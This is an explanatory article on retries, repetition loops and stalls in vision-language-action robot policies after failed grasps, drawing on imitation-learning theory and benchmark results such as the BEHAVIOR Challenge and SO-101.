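# Retrying after failure in vision-language-action robot policies

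## What a retry is, and how these robot policies work

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", into robot movements. In robotics, a policy is any function from what a robot observes to what it does. Engineers usually make a VLA policy by taking a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures, and training it further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) dates the first VLA policy, RT-2, to July 2023. The survey, from just over three years later, covers 38 VLA policies in object handling alone.

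Robots that run on these policies often fail at a single step of a longer task. A retry is another attempt the policy makes at that step without human help. Some robots retry, some never do, and some repeat the same failed movement until somebody stops them.

### A gripper closes beside a cup

A robot arm reaching for a cup may stop a centimetre too far to the left and close its gripper on empty air. This is a common failure. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) ran four robot policies on tasks such as putting a sponge into a pot, and sorted 180 failures by the earliest error in each. The largest group, at 32%, was errors in the approach or the grasp, which included closing the gripper on air. When the researchers moved the objects to new places, two of the policies still brought the gripper to roughly the right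 spot about 80% of the time, but then failed because of small misalignments, less than a centimetre for the sponge.

The policy is a neural network that takes in the current images from one or more cameras, the instruction, and the robot's joint angles and gripper opening. It outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions. In symbols, the policy is π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a chunk Aₜ given the observation oₜ = (Iₜ, ℓₜ, qₜ), where Iₜ is the images, ℓₜ is the instruction, and qₜ is the joint angles and gripper opening. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, then the cameras supply new images and the cycle repeats.

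*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent policy from the company Physical Intelligence. The policy takes in up to four camera views and outputs actions in chunks of 50, of which the robot executes 15 or 25. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so a new chunk takes over every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If the arm beside the cup misses its grasp, the chunk that closed the gripper may also contain the first part of the lift. In that case the arm starts to rise before any image of the empty gripper can affect it. A retry can begin only with a later chunk.

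Many policies, including π0.7, produce a chunk by starting from random noise and turning it into actions in a few steps. A second reach may therefore differ slightly from the first by chance alone, even if the image is the same. Other policies always produce the same chunk from the same input.

Most VLA policies are also memoryless, meaning they choose each action from only the current observation and instruction. Kadam and Parsa give two reasons for this design: long histories take a lot of compute to process, and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. A memoryless policy can still respond to a missed grasp while the camera shows the cup on the table and the gripper closed on nothing. But once the gripper has reopened and the arm is back above the table, the image may match the one from before the first attempt, a problem researchers call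 state aliasing. *MemBodied* (2026) gives an example in which a robot tests batteries in one orientation, the meter registers the failure and returns to rest, and the image then no longer shows what the robot tried. Some policies do use past observations. π0.7, for example, takes up to six past frames from each camera, spaced one second apart.

### Where the movements come from

A VLA policy learns the reaching movement mostly from recordings of teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot, for example with virtual-reality controllers, while a computer stores the images, joint positions and commands. Each recording of a person performing a task this way is called a demonstration. Imitation learning then trains the network to reproduce the operator's actions by raising log π(Aₜ | oₜ), the log-probability the network assigns to those actions, for every moment of every recording. This objective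 doesn't measure whether the cup reaches the shelf. If operators reached again after a miss, the network has second reaches to copy; otherwise it has to generalise from first reaches.

Training usually has two stages. Pretraining covers many tasks and often many robots. For example, π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, was pretrained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to one robot or one task with far less data. Several research groups have needed only about 50 demonstrations per task, and Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 for most of their tasks and 200 for folding a pair of shorts. A dataset that small may contain few or no missed grasps.

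Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning further trains a policy on its own attempts, using a reward to score them. Each attempt, from the start to success, failure or time-out, is called a rollout. *FoRe* (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a single grasp, starting from the position in which a failed grasp leaves the arm. An attempt scores 1 if the object stays in the gripper during a test lift and 0 otherwise. The researchers run a group of attempts from the same starting point and subtract the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training then makes the successful movements more likely and, unlike plain imitation, uses the negative scores to make the failed ones less likely.

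### What happens to failed recordings

Teleoperation is hard, and a large share of the attempts in a recording session can fail. *FOMI* (2026) reports results for picking up a fragile chip, from three operators with three ten-minute sessions each. They succeeded 2 times and failed 92 times with virtual-reality controllers. The best set-up, a hand-held device used without a robot, still had 28 failures and 198 successes.

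Operators usually discard failed demonstrations, a practice that Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) describe as typical of the field in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*. *The Failure Data You're Throwing Away*, from the data-labelling software maker Label Studio, gives an example in which the gripper slips, the mug tips over, and the operator marks the episode as failed and keeps recording until there are enough good ones. Operators discard the failures because imitation learning copies whatever is in the training data, so a recording of a missed grasp trains the network to miss. Engineers could penalise the failed movements instead, but Park and colleagues point out that such penalties are hard to tune without distorting the rest of the policy. The resulting policy, in the terms of *Failing Forward* (2026), models only the actions in successful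 demonstrations.

Even so, a successful recording can include failed tries. In *mimic-one* (2025), operators label an episode a success or a failure according to whether they completed the task. *FOMI* counts an attempt as failed only if the operator needs more than two retries or can no longer retry, for instance because the chip has broken. Under either rule, a recording in which the operator misses the cup, opens the gripper and gets it on the second try stays in the data. Such recordings are one plausible reason that policies retry without being deliberately trained to.

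Some teams deliberately add recoveries from failure to the training data. For example, an operator may take over after the robot fails and record a correction. Ai and colleagues also keep failed episodes, which they call a significant departure from classic VLA training. People score each episode's quality from 1 to 5 and mark any stretches that contain a mistake, such as a missed grasp. When the robot runs, its prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistake.

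### Four things that look like a retry

The arm beside the cup may move to the shelf with an empty gripper and open it there, instead of going back for the cup. Peng and colleagues suggest that, along with the shortage of retries in the training data, relying too heavily on joint positions may be partly to blame. In successful demonstrations, the arm's position tracks the progress of the task, so a raised arm normally means that the robot is carrying something. A network that relies too heavily on this cue will output carrying movements even when the gripper is empty.

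When the arm does seem to try again, a viewer may be watching any of four different things.

Continuous adjustment before contact is ordinary steering, not a retry in the sense above, because no grasp has failed yet. For example, the gripper may drift to the left of the cup, come back, and then close around it. The policy corrects its course between action chunks using new images.

A robot may also repeat the same attempt. For example, its fingers close on air, the gripper opens, the arm returns to the same spot, and the fingers close on air again. Hao, Syed and colleagues (2026) observe in *FAR* that naive retries often repeat the same mistakes. Repeating an attempt can still help, because the cup may have moved in the meantime or the random part of the chunk may come out better. If the robot keeps repeating the attempt without progress, it is in a repetition loop.

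A changed retry uses a different strategy from the one that failed. *MEM* (2026) describes a robot that changes its grasp height when picking up a chopstick and one that tries opening a fridge door in the other direction. Changed retries are not always easy to distinguish from repetition. A second reach that lands half a centimetre away could be a response to the miss or just noise, and one video is rarely enough to tell which.

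Finally, engineers can script a retry outside the network. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 simulated household tasks, with a VLA policy plus "correction rules" specific to the contest (*Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model*, 2025). A later entrant's report, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), lists "gripper correction" among the winning system's parts. In FoRe, a hand-written rule starts the retry, but a trained network supplies the movement. The rule compares the measured force with a threshold, and if the command to grip is on while the force is near zero, it hands control to a separate network for retries.

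*Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot whose policy keeps a written record of the task. After a failed grasp, the policy can record that the object is not secure, issue the subtask of reopening the gripper, and try again, with no separate recovery controller. On video, this robot could look exactly like one with a scripted retry, so telling them apart requires a description of the system.

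Some newer systems fall outside the scheme. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from October and November 2026, control robot arms by writing and running code, which Kadam and Parsa do not count as acting as a VLA policy. In these systems, a retry could be a loop in the code the model wrote.

### Telling them apart

An observer needs to establish that a failure happened, what the robot did next, how many attempts it made, and how the run ended.

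Identifying a retry starts with finding the failure, because without one, retrying is hard to distinguish from steering. A force sensor or a person reviewing the video can mark when the gripper closed on nothing. The next action then shows whether the arm carried on, froze, repeated the same motion or did something new.

The number of attempts matters because a robot can succeed more often just by trying more times, without learning from its failures. If each reach for a cup has a 30% chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in n reaches is 1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ, which is 76% after four. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) proposes a cleaner measure for policies with memory. It compares the success rate on the nth attempt alone when the memory of earlier attempts is intact with the rate when that memory is cleared, holding everything else constant.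 Only the difference between the two rates is evidence that the robot made use of its failures.

A policy can also repeat an attempt without ever recovering. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) separately counts repetition loops, opportunities to recover and actual recoveries. One policy it covers is ACT, a small imitation-learning policy that takes no language instruction. When ACT sorted objects by colour, the evaluators counted repetition loops in 19 episodes, seven opportunities to recover and no recoveries.

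Most published results contain much less than this. Zhang and colleagues ended each trial at success, a time limit or a safety stop, and counted the last two as failures. This is a reasonable way to score a task, but it gives an arm that keeps grasping at nothing until time runs out the same score as an arm that freezes after one miss. The success rate doesn't show what produces a second reach, whether that reach changes in response to the failure, or when the robot stops if the cup stays where it is. In a laboratory, the time limit usually determines when the robot stops, but a robot that works unattended has no such limit unless somebody builds one in.

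## Theory: why a copying policy retries, stalls or loops

Imitation learning trains a policy on images recorded while a human operator controlled the movements, but when the robot runs, the images depend on the policy's own actions. If the gripper drifts half a centimetre to the left, the camera image differs slightly from any in the recordings. The policy's next action is then less reliable and may lead to an image even less like the recordings. Researchers use the term distribution shift for this difference between the training situations and those the robot encounters.

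### How fast errors can add up

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved the standard result on distribution shift in a 2010 paper, before VLA policies existed. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates and builds on it. Suppose a task has T steps, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the situations the expert visits. Each step gets a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 could stand for a step spent on the wrong movement. For plain copying, the policy's expected total penalty is then at most the expert's plus T²ε.

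An error can occur at any step, which contributes one factor of T. The second factor comes from the worst case, in which every later step is also wrong because the recordings never covered that situation.

For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, T²ε = 100² × 0.01 = 100. That is the most steps a policy could get wrong in such a task, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The worst case is possible, though, because a policy whose errors all fall on the first step still has an average error of only 1% over the 100 steps, yet is off course from the start. If the errors are spread evenly, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 63%, and a policy that never recovers spends about 37 steps on the wrong movement on average. Where a second mistake can undo the first, as in a sequence-prediction example that Ross and colleagues quote, the expected number of mistakes is T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε)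 + 1/2, or about 29.

The second bound applies to a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself. Its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to 1. If a missed grasp takes ten steps to put right, u is 10 and so is the bound. If the error knocks the cup off the table, u may be close to 100, and the bound is no better than for plain copying. The improvement therefore depends on whether an expert could repair the error, which for a missed grasp means retrying.

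Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get a policy of this kind. In each round, the current policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the next policy trains on all the data so far. DAgger's guarantee has the same uTε term plus a constant, and requires a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT.

Both bounds count an action as simply right or wrong. Joint commands are continuous numbers that almost never match an operator's exactly, so by that count a robot policy would be wrong nearly all the time. Later theory measures the error differently, and its results depend heavily on the assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses training on log-probabilities and proves that, for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the length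 of the task. For continuous movements, errors can in the worst case grow exponentially with T, much faster than T², even in systems that look harmless. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunks prevent this if the robot is stable without the policy's feedback, meaning that the effect of a small command error fades by itself. Many arms come close to this because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling them to the commanded position. For less stable systems, they add noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the data include recoveries from small deviations.

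Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, derive a worst case that grows as 2ᵀε for a policy that outputs one action at a time, where ε is a distance between actions, not a probability. Under position control the growth is closer to T²ε, and chunks of k actions reduce it to about T²ε/k. The later actions in a chunk are based on an image taken before some of the drift. On 90 simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, single-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time and chunked ones 89.2%, though Lazzati and colleagues attribute only part of that gap to compounding error. For retries, the drawback of chunks is a slower response to a miss.

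None of these bounds describes what the arm does after a miss. That depends on which recorded images the new image resembles.

### A retry that nobody demonstrated

Suppose every recording shows the robot grasping the cup on its first try. When the robot runs the policy, its gripper misses the cup and closes on air, and the arm begins to lift. The cup is still on the table, and in the recordings, the gripper is open and moving towards the cup when the cup is on the table. If the cup's position influences the policy more than the closed gripper and raised arm do, the policy opens the gripper and lowers the arm. With the gripper open above the table, the scene looks as it did before the first attempt.

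If the observation after the miss, o′, is the same as the observation at the start, o, then π(A | o′) = π(A | o), and a memoryless policy starts the approach again with the same probabilities as the first time. State aliasing helps here because the right action after the miss happens to be the same as the right action at the start. The policy can retry without a record of the failure or an example of a second reach.

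A copying policy can get stuck after a missed grasp because it rarely learns to reopen the gripper. The demonstrations for the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge contain no recoveries, and Larchenko and colleagues report that they include almost no data in which the robot opens its gripper after closing it. When their robot closed its gripper on air, it stayed stuck. After training on all 50 tasks, it sometimes opened the gripper unprompted, but too rarely to improve the success rate much. They then added a rule that fully opened the gripper whenever it was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in the training data. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where missed grasps were common. As the aliasing account predicts, returning the robot to a familiar situation was enough for it to retry with the approach it had already copied.

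### The same image, the same mistake

If the first reach missed because the policy misjudged the cup's position, an identical image leads to the same misjudgement, and the policy repeats the failed reach in a loop. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), a program plays a guessing game that isolates this effect. It sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name the category. It loses a point for each wrong guess and sees the same picture until it guesses right. A standard reinforcement-learning method produced a deterministic memoryless policy, which either got the picture right at once or repeated the same wrong answer at every later step. Two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first error, and the other worked through the remaining answers by elimination. All three performed equally well in training, so their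 training scores did not show which one would loop.

Both variants need some memory, if only of the fact that a guess has failed. A memoryless policy can instead act at random all the time. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, illustrates this with two hidden states that look the same. Action A is right in one state and action B in the other. A right action earns one point and switches the state, while a wrong one loses one point and leaves the state unchanged. Over ten steps, the best deterministic memoryless policy scores −8, because it is right once and then wrong nine times. Choosing at random scores 0 on average. Alternating between A and B, which requires remembering the last action, scores at least 8, and a policy that could see the hidden state would score 10. Random choice therefore breaks the loop,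 but works much less well than remembering what has been tried.

Robot policies behave similarly when the image leaves out the relevant fact. In one simulated task in *MemBodied*, the robot has to move one of two identical blocks, and the correct one depends only on the starting layout, which is no longer visible. The memoryless policy moved a block in 40 of 50 rollouts. It took the left one 37 times and chose correctly 20 times, no better than chance. The missing fact can also be that a step has succeeded. *ActiveArena* (2026) describes π0.5, another Physical Intelligence policy, returning to a block it had already placed and handling it repeatedly. An observer could mistake this for persistence after failure, although no failure had occurred.

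Two situations can also look alike to a policy because it lacks the right sensor. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), a robot hand picks objects out of clutter, and its cameras often cannot distinguish a good grip from a bad one before the lift. The vision-only policy repeatedly lifted, failed and grasped again. In one case, the researchers started a policy with touch feedback from the position where a vision-only run had ended, and it adjusted its grip and lifted the object. The object was therefore still within reach when the vision-only run ended, though a single case is little evidence of how often this works.

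Two images can differ and still lead the network to the same action. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) removed a bottle of salad dressing from a simulated scene, and the policy still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed the gripper. A robot running such a policy may keep reaching for the same place after the object has fallen to the floor.

### Three ways to stall

When the scene after a failure resembles nothing in the recordings, the training objective doesn't determine the next action, and the arm may hardly move. The stuck BEHAVIOR robot is an example. But stalls can also happen in situations that the recordings cover.

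One source of stalls is the operator's pauses. Lazzati and colleagues describe a task in which people stop for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, perhaps to check the grip, before they pull. The images barely change during the pause, so a memoryless policy can't tell how long it has waited. If people wait nine steps and then pull, the policy learns only that they wait nine times out of ten in this situation. If it samples its actions in that proportion, it waits nine steps on average, but in about 4% of cases it waits more than 30. If it always outputs the most common action, it never pulls.

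Replanning can produce a third kind of stall, even when every chunk contains the right action. *VREgo* (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations recorded with virtual-reality headsets, in which people let go of a cube about a second after setting it down. In one episode, the policy made 155 predictions, each a 50-step chunk. With the gripper closed, 144 of them included the release, always at step 48. Each new chunk replaced the old one before the robot reached that step, so the release kept being postponed. In the 67 episodes in which this policy set the cube down, it opened the gripper only nine times. Changing the current grasp state in the policy's input changed the start of the prediction in 146 of the 155 calls, whereas blanking the camera image changed nothing.

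A policy may stall because it keeps predicting the same ineffective action, rather than because it is switching between two plans. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) tested both explanations and found that the variance of the actions was about six times lower in idle states than elsewhere, which supports the first. For one policy on a suite of two-arm tasks, 84.9% of failures were of this idle kind. On this account, a stall is similar to a repetition loop, except that the policy repeats a tiny movement instead of a whole reach.

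### What noise and small changes can do

The random noise in many policies' actions can break a loop if the variation it causes is large enough compared with the error. Suppose a grasp works if the gripper lands within 5 mm of the cup's centre, and the policy always aims 8 mm too far left, with random scatter around that point. If the scatter has a standard deviation of 1 mm, about one reach in 740 succeeds. If it is 3 mm, about one reach in six succeeds, and five reaches give a 58% chance of at least one success.

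Measurements suggest that the scatter is usually small. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) sampled many actions for the same observation, at moments when two different movements would have been equally good. The samples formed single clusters rather than a separate group for each strategy. When the researchers replaced the random noise with zeros, success went from 80% to 78% on a tool-hanging task and stayed at 97% on a pushing task.

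Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use the pushing task in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*. A T-shaped block has to turn 180 degrees, and the robot can push it clockwise or counterclockwise. They balanced the two directions exactly in every batch of training data and trained ten policies from different random starting weights. On average, 97.6% of a policy's rollouts went in its preferred direction, and eight of the ten policies never used the other one in 50 rollouts. Their explanation is that training pairs each action with unrelated noise, so the network learns a blurred response to noise between the two strategies, and small biases tip nearly every sample to one side. Matching noise to similar actions during training made the rarer direction 6 to 14.6 times as common across three simulated tasks, so the collapse is not inherent in the sampling method.

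Sampling actions at random does not guarantee that a policy will try different strategies. If a robot had a 2.4% chance of switching strategy at each retry, it would have a 22% chance of switching at least once in ten retries. For most of the ten policies, the true chance was probably much lower. These were small policies trained on one task each, and the rollouts began from a normal start, not from a failure. A large VLA policy trained on more varied data may vary its strategy more.

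Changes in the scene are a separate source of variation. A failed grasp often nudges the cup, and the arm may return to a slightly different position. The new image can lead to a better aim, which ends the loop without the policy remembering the miss. It can equally lead to a worse aim, or the cup can roll out of reach. A simulation with a fixed scene and a deterministic policy may have neither noise nor nudges, so loops there could repeat more exactly than on a real table.

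Adding memory doesn't always solve the problem, because the policy may not have seen a similar history of failures in its demonstrations. *MEM* gives the example of a policy that keeps a list of its past subtasks. "Pick up bowl" usually appears once in the demonstrations, but after three failed attempts the list contains it three times. This distribution shift can make the policy's next actions worse.

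### What three attempts are worth

How much retrying raises the success rate depends on whether the attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose a robot grasps a cup on 60% of first attempts. If each retry also has a 60% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, the robot grasps the cup within three attempts with probability 1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 93.6%.

Now suppose the policy's strategy always fails in 30% of scenes, perhaps because the cup's handle points the wrong way, and works 85.7% of the time in the rest. The first attempt still succeeds 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.857). The chance of succeeding within three attempts is 69.8% (0.7 × (1 − 0.143³)), and further attempts can't raise it above 70%.

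| Attempts allowed | Total success, independent attempts | Total success, strategy useless in 30% of scenes | Chance that the last attempt works after earlier misses, same 30% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 68.6% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 69.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 70.0% | below 0.1% |

The two robots perform the same on the first attempt but differ on the second, because a miss is evidence about the scene. After one miss, the probability that the scene is hopeless rises from 30% to 75%, and after two it is 95%. More generally, if p is the chance of success in a particular scene and stays fixed during the run, the probability of succeeding within n attempts is 1 − E[(1 − p)ⁿ], where E is the average over scenes. For a given average p, any variation between scenes makes this probability lower than it would be if attempts were independent.

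Existing measurements point to strong correlation. *CoachSI* (2026) let two policies continue from states in which they had stalled on long simulated household tasks, and 97% of the continuations made no progress within 320 steps. Yet the VLA policy completed 86.2% of individual subgoals when it was given them as separate tasks. When the correct next subgoal replaced the overall instruction, it was 4.6 times as likely to be completed, a gain of 10.5 percentage points. This implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so most stalls persisted even with the right instruction.

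*Let It Be Simple* (2026) distinguishes more clearly between failures caused by an unsolvable scene and those caused by the policy. The researchers removed the robot's joint and gripper readings from a small policy's input, collected its failures in simulation, and restarted from exact copies of the scene just before or at the grasp. The same policy recovered in 5.6% of cases. A policy with the readings recovered in 94.4% of restarts before the grasp and 91.7% of restarts at the grasp, so nearly all the scenes were solvable and the repeated failures came from the first policy. The result also complicates the suggestion by Peng and colleagues that policies rely too heavily on joint positions, since the policy without them did far worse.

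Retrying in a different way can break the correlation between attempts. If the robot in the example switched after its first miss to a grasp that works 60% of the time in both kinds of scene, two attempts would succeed 84% of the time instead of 68.6%. Without a change, a fourth attempt after three misses has only about a 0.6% chance of success, so there is little reason to make it. But a memoryless policy keeps no count of its misses, so if the image still looks like the start of the task, it begins the fourth attempt just as it began the first.

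## Observations of policies trained on ordinary demonstrations

Two teams in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge trained policies on successful demonstrations and described what the simulated robot did after a failure. One team rarely saw the robot reopen an empty gripper on its own, while the other reported that retrying emerged from training. Neither team counted retries, and the best counts come from later benchmarks, one of which used a real robot arm.

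### Two accounts of one contest

The BEHAVIOR Challenge gave every team the same 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations, totalling more than 1,200 hours. The simulated robot had two arms and a mobile base, and its tasks ranged from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranked entries by q-score, the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfied. The winners, Larchenko and colleagues, scored 26% on held-out episodes and fully completed 12% of them.

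The winners attribute the lack of recoveries in the data to how it was recorded. Operators worked through each task in steps, and whenever they failed a step, the simulator went back to the start of that step and the recording left out the failed attempt.

Small deviations often made the policy freeze or output seemingly random actions because the recordings covered a narrow range of situations. The rule for reopening a gripper that had closed without grasping anything had to depend on the stage of the task, because the gripper should be closed while the robot is carrying something. The policy estimated the current stage from the camera images, and the estimate changed only when recent predictions agreed.

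In a small comparison of 39 episodes from 13 tasks, the q-score was 2.2 times as high with the rule as without it. The effect over all 50 tasks may be smaller, since Larchenko and colleagues report the doubled success rate only for tasks where missed grasps were common. As described, the rule does not count misses, so it can reopen the gripper repeatedly until the episode times out at twice the average demonstration length.

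Larchenko and colleagues call unprompted recovery rare and of little benefit when discussing the gripper rule, but elsewhere they call recovery learned across tasks a key factor in improving the policy. Versions trained on a single task never recovered, while the version trained on all 50 recovered in many ways, such as picking up fallen objects. The two assessments seem to conflict, but they may refer to different behaviours. A robot that has released an object in the wrong place already has an open gripper and can start a new approach, whereas one that has closed its gripper without grasping anything must open it first.

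The other account is *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a post by an engineering student at the University of Toronto. The student's team worked on the challenge for six weeks and scored 1.78%. No entry on the leaderboard has that score, so it may come from the team's own evaluation. After training on 22 tasks, the policy began to retry and reposition itself, although the student says no demonstration contained such behaviour. When the robot failed to grasp an object, it backed up, turned and tried again. When it hit a door frame, it changed its approach angle. The post has no counts of failures, retries or successful second attempts.

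Both teams saw recoveries after training on many tasks, so they disagree mainly about how common recoveries were. The winners' evidence is stronger, because their rule would have added little if the policy had usually reopened its gripper unprompted. The student's observations are compatible with a low rate, because a policy that scores 1.78% fails so often that observers have many chances to notice a retry. If the robot missed 500 grasps and retried after 2% of them, the team would have seen ten retries. In some of the student's examples, the gripper may never have closed. A robot that stops short of an object or bumps into a door frame can try again without reopening its gripper.

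### Whether retrying emerged

Several ordinary causes could explain the retries. The student calls them emergent because nobody trained the policy to retry and the team noticed the behaviour only after training.

The demonstrations may contain some retries. There are 4,400 recordings (22 tasks with 200 demonstrations each), or roughly 500 hours, and the student doesn't describe searching them for retries. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning team's entry for the following year, when the dataset grew to 100 tasks but kept the original recordings. The team writes that the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries, but its procedure for dividing the recordings into stages allows for retries, so at least a few recordings probably show one.

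A policy can also learn to open its gripper from demonstrations that contain no misses. Operators open the gripper whenever they put something down, and across more tasks they do so in more places and arm positions. After a miss, the image may look enough like one of these situations for the policy to open the gripper. Once the gripper is open and the object is in view, state aliasing is enough to restart the approach. Larchenko and colleagues similarly suggested in 2025 that a wider range of tasks exposes the policy to more situations.

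Neither team separated the number of tasks from the amount of training. The winners trained on all 50 tasks for 15 days on eight data-centre GPUs and still concluded that their policy was undertrained. In 2026 they trained its successor for longer. Larchenko and colleagues found that extra recordings of recoveries improved performance on individual tasks at first, but that the policy closed most of the gap without them as ordinary training continued. Recovery may therefore improve gradually with training, rather than appear once the data cover enough tasks.

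The student's team also changed the policy's inputs. An early version jittered in place because it had learned to predict each action by continuing whatever motion the joint positions implied. To make the policy rely more on its cameras, the team then hid the joint positions for part of the training, 60% of the time at first and less often later. This change could have caused retries regardless of the number of tasks, since a policy that relies too heavily on joint positions may carry on with an empty gripper. The direction of this effect is uncertain, though, because in *Let It Be Simple* a policy without joint readings recovered far less often than one that had them.

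A second attempt can also succeed by luck. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a method that moves the arm back towards an earlier position after a predicted failure and lets the unchanged policy try again. The method reduced failures by 19–48% on a set of long simulated tasks, without recovery demonstrations or retraining. The experiments don't separate the effects of random noise, a changed scene and an inexact return, but all three could also help a robot that backs away on its own.

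Measurements in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) suggest how much luck can affect whether a policy succeeds. On two simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 31% and 35% of single rollouts, but at least one of 32 independent rollouts almost always succeeded. If each group of 32 started from the same scene, π0.5 could succeed from almost every scene. However, each rollout was a fresh start, whereas a robot that retries has to continue from the state its failed attempt left.

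To test emergence directly, an experimenter could save simulator states in which the gripper has just closed on air, start several policies from those states, and count how often each one reopened the gripper, reached again and succeeded. The policies would have the same number of training steps but different numbers of training tasks, and some would train with their joint positions hidden. The winning team's 2026 software already saves a restorable state every 30 simulation steps, so the experiment looks feasible. The two accounts support only the conclusion that policies trained on many tasks sometimes recover with few or no demonstrations of recovery. They don't establish how often this happens, or that it begins suddenly.

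### Committing to a plan or looking again

The student's post also compares two ways of executing the policy's predictions. At first, the policy predicted a new chunk of actions at every time step, and the robot executed an average of the overlapping predictions. The team then had the robot execute 50 actions, about two seconds' worth, before taking a new observation. Success on navigation rose from roughly 30% to 100%, and the student describes the overall improvement as threefold.

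The post doesn't give the number of runs, so it's unclear whether the difference is due to chance. These percentages would fit one success against three in three runs each, which could easily be chance, but chance would be an unlikely explanation with ten runs each.

The student thinks the policy kept switching between behaviors because it had no record of what it was doing. Halfway through a doorway, it could output the movements for opening the door again, and the robot would hit the door. If the policy instead executes 50 actions before using a new observation, the robot is through the doorway before the policy can switch. Averaging may also have contributed, because the average of "walk through" and "reach for the handle" may be a movement that does neither. The comparison changed both the averaging and the replanning interval, so we can't tell which one mattered.

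Larchenko and colleagues also got better results when the robot executed more actions before replanning. Their policy predicted 30 actions at a time, and the robot normally executed 26 of them, sped up to take two-thirds of a second. Executing only ten lowered the score, while smaller changes made no clear difference.

After a failure, the effect seems to reverse. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started policies from simulated scenes in which a robot had already failed. Success fell in all four groups of tasks as the number of actions executed per prediction rose from 4 to 32, or from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds. The two findings are compatible because a fixed plan prevents needless changes of plan when nothing has gone wrong, but delays the response after a missed grasp. A robot that executed fewer actions per prediction only around grasps might get both benefits. The 2025 winners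 did something related by turning off the speed-up whenever the gripper was opening or closing.

### Loops and recoveries on a real arm

Yi Yu and Xinchuan Qiu of Hiroshima University counted failures and recoveries on a real robot in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*. The SO-101 is a cheap, open-source tabletop arm with loose joints and imprecise motors. The tasks were to move a pen from left to right, sort coloured blocks, pack snacks into a box and insert a pen into a holder. Yu and Qiu recorded 100 demonstrations per task and used them to train ACT and three VLA policies: π0.5, SmolVLA and Wall-X. Each policy attempted each task 20 times, for 320 rollouts in total.

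They also count oscillating and redundant movements as repetition loops. A recovery means the policy restores a valid state after a failure and continues without help. The percentages in the last column below are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion based on few cases.

| Policy | Successes in 80 trials | Failed trials with a repetition loop | Recoveries per opportunity | 95% interval for recovery |
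|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 8 of 26 (31%) | 17–50% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 39 of 39 (100%) | 8 of 39 (21%) | 11–36% |
| ACT | 27 | 49 of 53 (92%) | 2 of 31 (6%) | 2–21% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 51 of 54 (94%) | 1 of 31 (3%) | 1–16% |

Loops occurred in over 90% of failed trials for every policy. A high rate is expected, because a robot that keeps moving until the trial ends without finishing its task will almost always repeat something. The published counts also leave out successful trials, including any in which a robot missed four times and then succeeded, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a robot in a loop is to get out of it.

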